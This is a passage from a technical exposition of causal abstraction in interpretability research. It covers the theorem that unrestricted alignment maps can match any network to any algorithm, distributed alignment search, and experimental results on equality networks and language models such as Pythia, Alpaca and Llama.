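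The proof also needs room for the artificial states, which it gets from strict output-surjectivity. This condition means that in every layer, for every possible answer, some state makes the rest of the network give that answer a strictly higher probability than any other. Suppose that from one such state the network gives the most likely answer a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2. The first answer remains the most likely as long as no probability changes by 0.25 or more. Because the later layers are continuous, a small enough change to the state keeps the probabilities within that limit, so a whole ball of uncountably many states around the original gives the same answer. The proof therefore also relies on continuity, which is not among its five listed conditions, though the usual networks satisfy it when their values are treated as real numbers.

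Language models may fail strict output-surjectivity because of the softmax bottleneck. A language model scores each word by multiplying the numbers in its last hidden state by that word's weights and adding the results. If the state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has words, some words may never get the highest score. In an extreme case, the state is a single number h and three words have the weights −1, 0 and 1. Their scores are −h, 0 and h, so the middle word can tie with the others but never beat them both. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite Grivas and co-authors (2022), who found it possible in theory but rare in practice. For XOR and hierarchical equality, the assumption is easy to meet, since a network that gives each answer for some inputs already passes through a suitable state in every layer.

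The network must also have room for the algorithm. Each variable needs its own neuron, variables that depend on one another must go into successive layers, and every layer needs at least one spare neuron. An algorithm with five sequential intermediate steps cannot match an equality network with three hidden layers. The spare neuron makes room for a coordinate like r. Without it, swapping v would replace the whole state, and the network would give the source's answer. In the XOR task with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, it would output 1, while the copying algorithm gives 1 XOR 1 = 0. One spare coordinate is enough for inputs of any length, because a single real number can encode any item on a countable list.

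Finally, the network must solve the task on every input. Otherwise its output would sometimes differ from the algorithm's even without an intervention. The trained equality networks make occasional mistakes, so they don't strictly meet this assumption. A researcher can fix this by excluding the inputs that a network gets wrong, since the theorem also applies to a smaller set of inputs.

### The proof, layer by layer

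Sutter and colleagues build the alignment map one layer at a time, starting from the inputs. They begin by assigning each variable of the algorithm to a coordinate in some layer, in an order that respects which variables depend on which. They then prove that they can choose the map in each layer so that three conditions hold:

1. Each variable assigned to this layer can be read off from its own coordinate, whatever the input was and whatever interventions took place in earlier layers.
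2. If the network runs on from this layer without further intervention, it gives the algorithm's answer. This has to hold after interventions in this layer as well as in earlier ones.
3. The spare coordinates contain enough information to recover every variable assigned to earlier layers.

The map leaves the input layer unchanged. The input variables can be read directly, the network gives the right answer because it solves the task, and there are no earlier variables to recover.

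Suppose the conditions hold for one layer. If no variable belongs to the next layer, that layer's coordinates can stay equal to its activations. The network continues as before, so its answers are still right, and injectivity ensures that no information about earlier variables is lost.

If the layer does have variables, the construction begins with the countably many states that reach it from all inputs and all permitted interventions in earlier layers. Each state receives new coordinates, chosen so that any two states differ in every coordinate. Any one coordinate therefore identifies the state, and with it the values of all earlier variables. The first condition holds because a new variable depends only on earlier ones, so its value can be worked out from its coordinate. The second holds because there has been no intervention in this layer yet, so the network's outputs are the same as when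 it ran on from the previous layer. The third holds because the spare coordinates also identify the state.

Interventions in the layer then mix coordinates from different states, as the swap did in the XOR network. For each new mixture, the proof computes the value every variable would take and the answer the algorithm would give. It then assigns the mixture to an unused state from which the network gives that answer. There are countably many mixtures and uncountably many suitable states for each answer, so every mixture can have its own state. This satisfies the second condition, and filling in the remaining points completes the map. After the last layer, the network agrees with the algorithm under every permitted intervention.

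When an algorithm has variables in several layers and injectivity covers only the states that inputs produce, two artificial states might still merge in a later layer, and the third condition would then fail there. One can avoid this by choosing artificial states that never merge. Such a choice is possible because the later layers are continuous, so the states that lead to a given answer produce uncountably many different states in each later hidden layer.

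The construction determines the algorithm's answer before it chooses an artificial state. The only information this choice uses about how the network computes its own answers is which regions of activation space lead to which answer, so the same proof works for every algorithm that fits.

### The number of artificial states

Counting the artificial states gives a sense of how much the map has to supply. The counts here are simple arithmetic on the construction, not figures from Sutter and colleagues. Let there be N inputs and one stored variable with k possible values. If, as in the XOR example, one coordinate holds the variable and another records the input, there are kN combinations. Ordinary runs produce N of them, so the map has to place

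kN − N = (k − 1)N

artificial states. For XOR this is (2 − 1) × 4 = 4. With 1,000 inputs, it is 1,000 for a binary variable and 999,000 for a variable with 1,000 values.

The general proof needs more artificial states, because it gives every state a different value in every coordinate, including the coordinate that holds the variable. That coordinate then has N values rather than k, and the map places N² − N artificial states. XOR would need 12 instead of 4, and 1,000 inputs would need 999,000 even for a binary variable. If two variables share a layer, as in the both-equalities algorithm, the number rises to N³ − N, which is 999,999,000 for 1,000 inputs.

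Under the general map, a swap produces an artificial state whenever the base and the source differ, even if the variable has the same value in both. The network's answers on ordinary inputs then hardly affect the score, because the map can place each artificial state wherever the answer is right. This may help explain how Sutter and colleagues found high-scoring maps even in networks that cannot do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

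A particular algorithm may need far fewer artificial states than these formulas give. For the copying algorithm, we could let the second coordinate hold b instead of r. The four combinations of a and b are the four inputs, so every swap takes the network to a state that some input produces, and we need no artificial states. This works for any algorithm that stores parts of the input, as long as the parts can be combined freely.

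Identity of first argument is such an algorithm. If a layer of the equality network is injective, one can in principle recover all four objects from its activations, replace x1 and convert the result back into activations. The network would then be in the state that an ordinary input produces, and it would nearly always answer correctly. The searches stayed at about 50% for this algorithm, so the number of artificial states can't explain their failure. A different difficulty is that the map would have to separate inputs whose activations differ only slightly.

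### In what sense the proof is a recipe

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and suggest that its proof might show how to construct interventions. For a finite list of inputs, it does. A researcher would run the network on every input and record the activations, then work out the algorithm's answer for every possible mixture of coordinates. For each answer, the researcher would need one state that produces it with a clear margin, and could place the artificial states close around that state. The resulting lookup table would give perfect control over the network with respect to any algorithm that fits.

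To build the table, the researcher must already know the network's state for every input and the algorithm's answer for every intervention, so the researcher learns nothing new about either by looking up an answer in it. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting, where a model memorizes its examples without learning a rule. They note that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

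Suppose the XOR network receives a new input in which a is 0.5 and b is 0. The activations are (0.5, 0), which is not one of the 14 points that the copying map moves, so v is 0.5 and r is 0. This value of r belongs to none of the four inputs, and the map gives no reason to expect that swapping v will have a sensible effect. Someone would have to add the new input and all its mixtures to the table by hand.

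The same example shows that the map need not be continuous. The activations (0, 0) have the coordinates (0, 1), while the activations (0.001, 0) keep the coordinates (0.001, 0), so two points 0.001 apart are mapped to points about 1 apart. This is allowed because an alignment map only has to be one-to-one and cover all states. With finitely many inputs, such jumps can be avoided in two or more dimensions, because a continuous map with a continuous inverse can carry any finite set of distinct points to any other set of the same size. But that map may have to stretch and fold the space severely between the points, and with infinitely many inputs a continuous map is not guaranteed to exist in general.

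The proof also treats the two XOR algorithms alike, although they relate differently to the network. The neuron h2 equals a AND b on all four inputs, so the AND algorithm needs no translation. Copying h2 from (1, 1) into any of the other three inputs makes the answer 0, and copying a zero into h2 on the input (1, 1) makes the answer 1, as in the AND algorithm.

No invertible linear map, including a rotation, works for the copying algorithm. Suppose the base is (0, 0), whose activations are both zero. The source (0, 1) has activations (2, 0), twice those of the source (1, 0). If the map is linear, swapping in v from (0, 1) therefore moves the state in the same direction as swapping it in from (1, 0), but twice as far. Since h1 − 3h2 starts at zero, its value also doubles. The copying algorithm outputs 1 when v comes from (1, 0), so h1 − 3h2 must be above 0.5 in that case for the network to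 match. It is then above 1 when v comes from (0, 1), so the network outputs 1 again, but the algorithm outputs 0. Restricting the map can therefore distinguish two algorithms to which the theorem applies equally.

Later work has not overturned the theorem, but it has raised doubts about how much restricting the maps helps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm, and adds that linear maps can also produce misleading matches. This can happen when one direction in a layer's activation space separates the inputs by some property and an unrelated direction changes the answer. A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping the value along the first also moves the activations along the second, even if the network never uses that property to decide its answer. Unlike the theorem, this result does not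 cover every algorithm, because the network must already contain both directions.

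## What happened when researchers searched for the interventions

To carry out an intervention, a researcher needs a particular map for a particular network. The proof of the existence theorem supplies one only as a lookup table, so in practice researchers choose a family of functions and use training to pick one of them. Whether this succeeds depends on four separate claims:

- A suitable map exists.
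- The chosen family of functions contains a suitable map.
- Training finds such a map from a limited number of examples.
- The map also works on inputs outside the training examples.

The theorem is only about existence, but the result of a search, usually reported as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), also bears on the other claims. A high score on new inputs supports all four, at least for the layer, algorithm and kind of input tested. A map that scores well on its training examples but badly on new inputs has memorized the examples. If the score is low even on the training examples, either the family contains no suitable map or training failed to find it, and we can't tell which from the score. A low score never rules out a suitable map, because there are always other families to try.

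### How distributed alignment search works

Most of these searches use distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. Until then, researchers had tried out sets of neurons by brute force. DAS starts from an arbitrary map and improves it by gradient descent, in these steps:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of new coordinates that each variable will get. For the two equalities in a layer of 16 units, this could be eight coordinates each.
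2. Start with an arbitrary invertible map from the layer's activations to the new coordinates.
3. Draw a base input, and a source input for each variable that the intervention changes. Run the algorithm with the source values swapped in and note its answer.
4. Run the network on the same inputs. Convert the activations to the new coordinates, copy each chosen variable's coordinates from its source into the base, convert the result back and let the later layers continue from there.
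5. Compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network now gives to the algorithm's answer. Adjust the map slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with many more inputs.
6. Stop adjusting the map and measure its IIA on new interventions.

The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the algorithm's answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. The search changes only the map, not the network's weights. Because the loss depends only on the final answer, the procedure doesn't directly check that the coordinates assigned to e1 hold the result of comparing x1 with x2.

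The two-neuron network that computes "x1 and x2" shows why small corrections can lead to the right map. Its neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Suppose we don't know this angle and search among maps that rotate the activations back by an angle θ. The table gives the network's output after two swaps of the first coordinate, both with (0, 1) as the base. An output above zero means True, and the algorithm outputs True in both cases.

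| θ | Output with source (1, 1) | Output with source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30° | 0.14 | −0.09 |

At θ = 0° the first swap gives the wrong answer. But its output rises steadily with θ, so a small increase in θ lowers the loss on this swap well before the answer changes. The second swap keeps θ from getting too large. Both swaps would also give the right answer at 15°, so a perfect score on a few interventions doesn't establish that the map is exactly right.

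### Three families of maps

Sutter and colleagues ran their searches with three families of maps. With identity maps, which leave the activations unchanged, the search only has to find a separate set of neurons for each variable. It adds neurons to each set one at a time, choosing those that lower the loss most, so it can miss neurons that help only in combination.

Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect the activation space and preserve all distances in it. For a layer of 16 units, such a matrix has 120 independent angles to adjust. Geiger and his co-authors used this linear family in 2023.

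The third family consists of reversible residual networks, a design that Gomez and co-authors published in 2017. Each layer of such a network splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = a + F(b)
b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are small neural networks. To undo the layer, we first compute b = b′ − G(a′) and then a = a′ − F(b). This works even if F and G themselves can't be inverted, so they can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Adding layers, or widening F and G, makes the map more flexible.

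With the usual choices of F and G, the maps in all three families are continuous, so they don't have jumps like those in the theorem's proof. But a finite list of inputs doesn't require such jumps.

### Hierarchical equality, layer by layer

In one of the first DAS experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a simple network that solved the hierarchical equality task perfectly. They then found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that computes both equalities. The learned rotation did at least as well as the best sets of neurons found by brute-force search. They also reported that they could not break down the representation of an equality into representations of the two objects compared, and concluded that the network stores the relation itself.

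Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own networks, using the two flexible families and the identity map, and added two more algorithms. They trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions and tested it on 10,000 others. Each equality held in half of the inputs. For the both-equalities algorithm, a third of the interventions changed e1, a third changed e2 and a third changed both.

| Algorithm | Identity map | Orthogonal matrix | Reversible network (ten layers) |
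|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | Generally the lowest scores | Much lower in layer 3 than before it | Close to 100% in all three layers |
| Left equality relation | Generally the lowest scores | Much lower in layer 3 than before it | Close to 100% in all three layers |
| Identity of first argument | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

The results for orthogonal matrices match the pattern from 2023. From these results alone, a researcher could conclude that the network stores the two equalities separately in its early layers and has merged them by the third layer. With reversible networks, the difference between layers disappears, which removes this evidence for where the network stores each variable.

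We can explain the fall in layer 3 without running a search. In the network Sutter and colleagues define, the output layer takes weighted sums of the third layer's activations, and the network answers True if the score for True minus the score for False is positive. Linear maps and their inverses also take only weighted sums, so after a swap of e1, the difference in scores is the sum of two numbers, A and B, where A depends only on the source and B depends only on the base.

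Now take one source in which x1 equals x2 and one in which it doesn't, and one base in which x3 equals x4 and one in which it doesn't. To match the algorithm, the network needs

A(equal) + B(equal) > 0
A(unequal) + B(unequal) > 0
A(equal) + B(unequal) < 0
A(unequal) + B(equal) < 0.

The first two lines add up to the same total as the last two, but for all four answers to be right, one total would have to be positive and the other negative. At least one answer must therefore be wrong. When the four cases are equally common, no linear map can score more than 75% in this layer. The same reasoning applies to swaps of e2 and to double swaps. The limit doesn't apply to a reversible network, because its inverse isn't a weighted sum.

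Some cases need a more flexible reversible network than others. When a reversible network had only one layer, its average score for the both-equalities algorithm in layer 1 rose as Sutter and colleagues widened F and G, and as they gave each variable more coordinates.

### Networks that had not learned the task

Sutter and colleagues also ran the searches on equality networks with random initial weights. In the best of five runs, with eight coordinates per variable, the most flexible map scored over 80% for the both-equalities algorithm in layer 1. The simpler maps reached high scores only gradually, as the network itself trained. Sutter and colleagues point out that the 2023 DAS paper had already found scores above chance in some random networks.

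The theorem does not cover these runs because it requires the network to solve the task. No map could make an untrained network match the algorithm perfectly. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing under any map, so the network gives its ordinary answer, which is often wrong. The high scores are possible because every example in this experiment includes a swap, and two random inputs are almost never the same. IIA measured this way can therefore be high even when the relation that the theorem describes is absent.

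The map itself most likely compares x1 with x2, since no one had trained the network to do so. The map is a reversible neural network that is also trained, so it can learn to compute the equalities from the activations it receives and then output states from which the random later layers produce the right answer. Memorization doesn't explain the result, because the test used new inputs and chance level was 50%.

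A second task allowed a sharper test. Its inputs have six objects, and the answer depends on p = (x1 = x2), q = (x3 = x4) and r = (x5 = x6). Two algorithms compute it:

- And-Or-And stores "p and q" and "q and r", and returns True if either is true.
- And-Or stores q and "p or r", and returns True if both are true.

In ordinarily trained networks, orthogonal matrices scored higher for And-Or than for And-Or-And, especially in the later layers, where the And-Or-And score fell towards 50%. Ten-layer reversible networks scored close to 100% for both. One-layer reversible networks never reached a perfect score for And-Or in layer 2, whatever their width, so a researcher who tried only those might have ruled out And-Or in that layer.

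Sutter and colleagues then trained one of the two algorithms into the network. They reversed the roles in DAS by fixing the map at the identity, with 12 neurons in layer 2 for each variable, and adjusting the network until its interventions matched the chosen algorithm. When they had trained in And-Or-And, identity maps and orthogonal matrices gave it a practically perfect score in that layer and gave And-Or about 75%. When they had trained in And-Or, it scored practically 100% and And-Or-And scored about 65%. Reversible networks, the most flexible maps, removed the difference almost completely in the first case and entirely in the second, so the scores no longer distinguished the algorithm the researchers had trained in from the alternative.

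### Language models and indirect objects

The largest networks in the study came from Pythia, a family of language models with copies available from many stages of training. Sutter and colleagues used four sizes, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The task was indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" with the right name, in this case Ana.

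The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The order is ABBA if the second name is repeated as the giver, as in this example, and ABAB if the first name is. The algorithm returns the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB. So if we swap in the value from "Carla and Dev went to the park. Carla gave a ball to", which is ABAB, the answer to the base sentence should change from Ana to Ben. The network must still take the name from the base sentence.

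Sutter and colleagues intervened in the middle layer and assigned the variable half of that layer's coordinates. They trained each map for two passes over a million interventions. Only the two larger models learned the task, but reversible networks reached 100% at all four sizes when the weights were still random. After full training, they did somewhat worse on the two smaller models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the states of these models may come to point in similar directions late in training, which would make their information harder for a map to extract.

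They followed the 410-million model through its training, during which it began to master the task at around step 3,000:

- Reversible networks with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training.
- Those with four layers did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000.
- Those with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training.
- Orthogonal matrices came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

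The theorem doesn't apply to most of these results, because it covers only models that solve the task. The untrained models, the two smaller models after training and the early copies of the largest model don't solve it. The trained models with 160 and 410 million parameters come closest to meeting the theorem's assumptions.

The search sometimes failed where the theorem gives reason to expect a map. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, with different random seeds. One model never learned the task, and another learned it but no search found a good map for it. The researchers suspect that the map was poorly trained, and they had not been able to tune the settings extensively.

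One successful search makes this plausible. For the untrained 31-million model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then fell suddenly. Two passes through a million examples in batches of 256 take about 7,800 steps. If the search had ended at step 6,000, it would have counted as a failure. The searches for the two smaller models also needed higher numerical precision and a larger learning rate to converge.

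### New names

The main experiment used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. In a further test on the 410-million-parameter model, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. Even complex maps now failed on the model with random weights. On the fully trained model, reversible networks still scored 100%, and orthogonal matrices did reasonably well.

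In their discussion, Sutter and colleagues describe this as a general failure of the learned maps on new names, but their detailed results show it only in the untrained model. The test is more useful than their description suggests, because it separates two networks that both scored perfectly when the names overlapped.

A likely reason is that the map has to do more in the untrained model. The later layers of the trained model can already produce either name in a sentence, so the map only has to find and change the information that determines which one they produce. The later layers of the untrained model cannot do this, so the map has to find states that happen to make them favour a particular name, and it can learn these only for names in its training examples.

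### The algorithm that copies the first object

For one algorithm, identity of first argument, IIA stayed at about 50% in the trained equality networks with every family of maps, even though Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations. They also measured IIA on the training examples to see whether the maps had memorized them. Training IIA never exceeded 55% with the usual 1,280,000 examples, but rose above 99% with only 1,000.

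So the large search had failed even on the inputs used for training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the reversible network probably lacked the capacity for the very complex function that the proof describes. A rough count supports this conclusion. If F and G each have one hidden layer of 16 units, a ten-layer reversible network for 16 activations has about 5,600 adjustable numbers. That could be enough to memorize 1,000 yes-or-no answers, but hardly enough for 1,280,000.

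The general proof uses far more artificial states, about 1.6 trillion for 1,280,000 inputs. The search requires much less, since it checks only the swaps that the researchers sampled. Even so, the map ran out of capacity long before the search covered anything close to the full table.

Capacity can't be the whole explanation, though, because a map could also replace x1 by a general rule that needs hardly any artificial states, and the search found neither that rule nor the table.

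The distances between activations suggest why the rule is hard to find. Sutter and colleagues compared the closest pairs of inputs that agree on both equalities with the closest pairs that don't. The pairs that agree are about twice as close in the inputs themselves, about 19 times as close in layer 1, and about 45 times as close in layer 3. The network has moved inputs with different objects closer together when they agree on both equalities, and a map for x1 has to separate them again.

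The map can't ignore these small differences. If the researcher draws base and source independently, the source's x1 almost never equals the base's x2, so the swap should make the first equality False. But when base and source are the same input, the swap can't change the equality's value. The map therefore has to give different results depending on whether the swapped coordinates belong to the same input as the rest, which requires information about the individual objects.

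During the first half of the equality network's training, the searches had some success with this algorithm, especially in layer 3, but that success disappeared in the second half. The searches used the same kinds of map throughout, so the network must have changed. This agrees with the 2023 finding that the representation of an equality doesn't break down into its objects. The maps were probably too small for the form in which the trained network keeps x1, so a larger map might still succeed.

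### Easy to find or hard to find

Two groups have drawn nearly opposite lessons from these experiments. Sutter and colleagues present them as evidence that the maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the interventions, despite knowing from the theorem that they exist, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them.

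The second account is wrong as a general description. Reversible networks did learn maps for both algorithms that compute equalities, both algorithms in the six-object task and the name-order algorithm in language models of every size. These maps also worked on new inputs of the same kind. But the account fits the results for identity of first argument, where several families failed on a network for which injectivity gave good reason to expect a map. The training run for which no search succeeded and the long plateau in the loss also show that finding a map can be difficult even for an easy algorithm.

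Flexible maps scored well even on untrained networks, so the two readings can't be reconciled by saying that searches succeed when the network really uses the algorithm's variables. The successful searches all involved a variable with only two values, which a small neural network can compute from the activations it receives. Identity of first argument has a variable with a practically unlimited number of values, and by the end of training the activations barely distinguish them.

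These searches also don't test the theorem for interventions in several layers at once. Every run that Sutter and colleagues report intervenes in a single layer, even when it changes two variables together. None of their six algorithms requires intervening in more than one layer at once, because none has an intermediate variable that depends on another.

A good map for each of two layers would not be enough, because maps that each score 100% alone could still fail together. Suppose one map works for e1 in layer 1 and another for e2 in layer 2. A swap in layer 1 can put layer 2 into a state that no ordinary input produces, and the second map was not trained on such states.

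## Interventions found in language models, and whether they belong to the network

The largest network in those experiments had 410 million parameters, and its algorithm had one intermediate variable with two values. Other researchers have run distributed alignment search (DAS) on models with seven or eight billion parameters, mostly with rotations, to look for variables such as the country a city belongs to or the digit carried in an addition. How well this works depends heavily on the variable. Because the search looks for swaps that change the output in the desired way, a high score may mean that it found a variable the network uses, or that it found a way to force an answer that the network's own variables would not produce.

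### Two comparisons in Alpaca

Alpaca is a language model with seven billion parameters, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, asked it to answer yes if a price lay between two bounds and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They considered four algorithms:

- Left boundary: store whether the price is above the lower bound, and do the rest in one step.
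- Both boundaries: store whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one.
- Midpoint distance: store the midpoint of the bounds, then check whether the price is close enough to it.
- Bracket identity: store the two bounds together as one interval.

Alpaca's state at each token consists of 4,096 numbers. In ordinary DAS, the researcher has to choose how many rotated coordinates to swap, and trying every possible number would take far too long. Boundless DAS, the version that Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the number along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and takes that share of the coordinate's value from the source. Near the upper edge b of a variable's block of coordinates, coordinate k has the weight

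1 / (1 + e^((k − b)/β)).

If the edge is at 100 and β is 50, coordinate 120 has a weight of 0.40, so the swap replaces 40% of its value. The weights change smoothly with b, which lets gradient descent move the edge. Training also shrinks β, and at β = 1 the same coordinate has almost no weight. For the final test, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the coordinates.

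They searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, one at a time. The last column below gives the approximate score of a random rotation, which is higher for two of the algorithms because their predictions are unbalanced.

| Algorithm | Best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 90% | 50% |
| Both boundaries | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint distance | 70% | 60% |
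| Bracket identity | 72% | 60% |

The two comparisons appeared most clearly around layer 10, at tokens shortly after the price, and again in later layers at the last token before the answer. The left-boundary score can exceed Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes moves the model out of a state that leads to a mistake.

The maps also worked in new settings. Wu and colleagues trained one with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49, and it scored 95% when tested with 2.51 and 5.51. The score was still 83% with irrelevant text before the instruction, or with "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No". As a control, they searched the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights. The maps there scored up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and dropped to 0% in the new settings. Sutter and colleagues later reached 100% on untrained models with more flexible maps, so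 this control is reassuring only when the maps are rotations.

These results support the claim that Alpaca compares the price with each bound. They don't show how it makes these comparisons, since the algorithms treat each comparison as a single step. They also don't explain why scores collapse at a few tokens between the two places where the comparisons appear.

### Facts about the same city

A language model that completes "Paris is in the continent of" must retrieve one of many facts about Paris. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether researchers can change one such fact without changing the others. If they swap Tokyo's continent into a run about Paris, the model should say that Paris is in Asia but that people there still speak French. RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

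Its score averages two numbers: how often a swap changes the targeted fact as intended, and how often it leaves the other facts alone. An intervention that does nothing fails completely on the first and succeeds completely on the second, so it scores about 50%. The results for Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters, look modest beside that figure:

| Method | New names | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
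| Swap the whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS that also trains on leaving other facts alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Some facts were harder to separate than others. Changing a city's country also changed its language, and changing its latitude changed its longitude. These pairs were hard to separate with all five methods that used training labels, whereas language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues point out that two facts may not be separable in a given model. But they looked only at the last token of each name, and their methods were linear, so the model might still represent the facts separately elsewhere or in another form.

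*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) widened the search by training a second neural network to read a description such as "the country of a city" and choose both the tokens and the directions to swap. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, this raised the average RAVEL score from 76.0% to 84.7% with a separate second network trained for each category. Swaps changed the targeted fact 93% of the time for verbs and physical objects, but only 55% of the time for Nobel laureates and 50% for occupations.

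The extra freedom also means the second network could score well without separating the facts. It could use the sentence to identify the requested fact and intervene only when that was the targeted fact. Sun and colleagues hid the relevant part of the sentence to prevent this. They also needed a penalty to stop the second network from spreading one source token over many base tokens. Without the penalty, the score was about 94% during training, but the solution failed once they required one-to-one swaps.

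For three-token city names, Sun and colleagues' best version usually read the fact from the last token but wrote it into the second-last. This is odd because, if a token stores a fact, one would expect to read and write it there. When they encouraged the second network to treat the reading and writing sides alike, the average fell to 76.9%. A single such network for all five kinds of thing scored 54.8%, close to the score for doing nothing, and it changed the targeted fact in at most 22% of cases.

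### Answer positions and carried digits

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to the same variables in several models. For multiple-choice questions, their algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then reads the letter at that position. Suppose the base question's answers are labelled A, B, C and D, and the source question's right answer is second and labelled T. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer T.

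The table gives IIA in the best layer for rotations found by DAS and, for comparison, for swaps of the whole state. The first two rows come from school science questions, the next three from RAVEL's cities and the last from two-digit addition.

| Variable | Gemma 2: DAS | Gemma 2: whole state | Llama 3.1: DAS | Llama 3.1: whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | 94% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
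| Answer position | 88% | 74% | 84% | 72% |
| Continent | 85% | 62% | 83% | 62% |
| Country | 67% | 57% | 64% | 53% |
| Language | 70% | 56% | 70% | 57% |
| Carried digit | 35% | 35% | 65% | 45% |

The high scores for the answer letter are weak evidence of a separate variable, since replacing the whole state works even better. By the last layers, the final token's state mostly determines the answer, so a swap can transfer the finished answer. The scores for the position are better evidence, because DAS beats replacing the whole state by 12 to 14 points.

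The carried digit is the clearest failure. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a 1 carries into the tens. If we swap in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The swap should always change the answer in half of the test examples, and about half the time in the rest, which are random. A swap that does nothing would therefore be right about a quarter of the time. Mueller and colleagues describe the results for Gemma as chance level and see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or that a rotation may be unable to isolate it.

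Work from 2026 has not resolved this. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports using Boundless DAS to search for the carry in four-digit problems at layer 7 of two versions of a model. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The test is stricter than the one in MIB because every swap must change exactly one digit. Scores were also low (3.1% and 9.4%) on the examples used to choose the map, so poor transfer to new problems can't be the main cause.

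Rotations have nevertheless remained common. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses them to look for the mechanism that keeps a person's pronouns consistent, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses them to test whether differences in number and in unit each influence a comparison. But less restricted maps can do better on the MIB variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes substantial gains from non-linear methods.

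Almost all the scores so far come from interventions in one layer at a time. Mueller and colleagues came closest to a search across layers, using GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on indirect object identification. Their algorithm has one variable for the position of the repeated name and another for the name itself. They looked for both in four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8. When they assigned each whole head to one variable, the best assignment used three heads across both layers for the position and one head in layer 8 for the name. But neither variable depends on the other, so the experiment doesn't test whether a variable set in one layer correctly determines another variable in the next. The theorem implies that interventions exist for such chains too, but none of these searches has found them in a language model.

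### A code that rotations cannot take apart

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the carry might have a non-linear code, and their example is one that Csordás and co-authors found in 2024. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence after reading it one item at a time into a single state. The networks distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude rather than direction. The first item might make a large contribution to the state and the next a much smaller one along the same directions. The paper calls this an onion representation, because one has to remove the outer layer to read the one beneath it.

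A simplified version with one number shows why a rotation fails. Let the state be h = a + 0.1b, where a and b are digits. The sequence (4, 7) gives 4.7 and (2, 9) gives 2.9. Replacing the 4 with the 2 while keeping the 7 should give 2.7. But the state has only one direction, so a linear swap gives 2.9 if it swaps that direction and 4.7 if it doesn't. The right map separates the whole part from the fraction, which requires rounding.

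Someone who knows the notation can change either digit alone, as with the digits of 4,217 in the theory of intervention algebras. A researcher who allowed only rotations would conclude that the network has no variable for either digit.

Some curved codes don't cause this problem. Engels and co-authors found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can still isolate it if the researcher allows two coordinates instead of one. In the onion code, the positions share the same directions, so no position has its own plane.

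A failed linear search is therefore weak evidence that a variable is missing. The existence theorem doesn't help here, since it guarantees a non-linear map whether or not the network has a code like this. One can justify a more flexible search by showing independently that the network uses a particular code, as Csordás and co-authors did, and then allowing only maps that fit that code.

### Networks with a built-in algorithm

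Most tests of the method are hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer. To create a test with a known answer, researchers can build an algorithm into a network and check whether the search finds it. Geiger and co-authors introduced interchange intervention training for this purpose in 2022. Sutter and colleagues used this technique, which reverses DAS, to train And-Or and And-Or-And into separate networks.

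Rotations recovered the right algorithm in both networks, but still gave the wrong one scores of about 75% and 65%. A simple calculation shows how a wrong algorithm can get such a score when p, q and r are independent and each true half the time. And-Or stores q and "p or r", and returns True if both are true. If a layer holds nothing useful except the final answer, we can assign that answer to q and an idle coordinate to "p or r".

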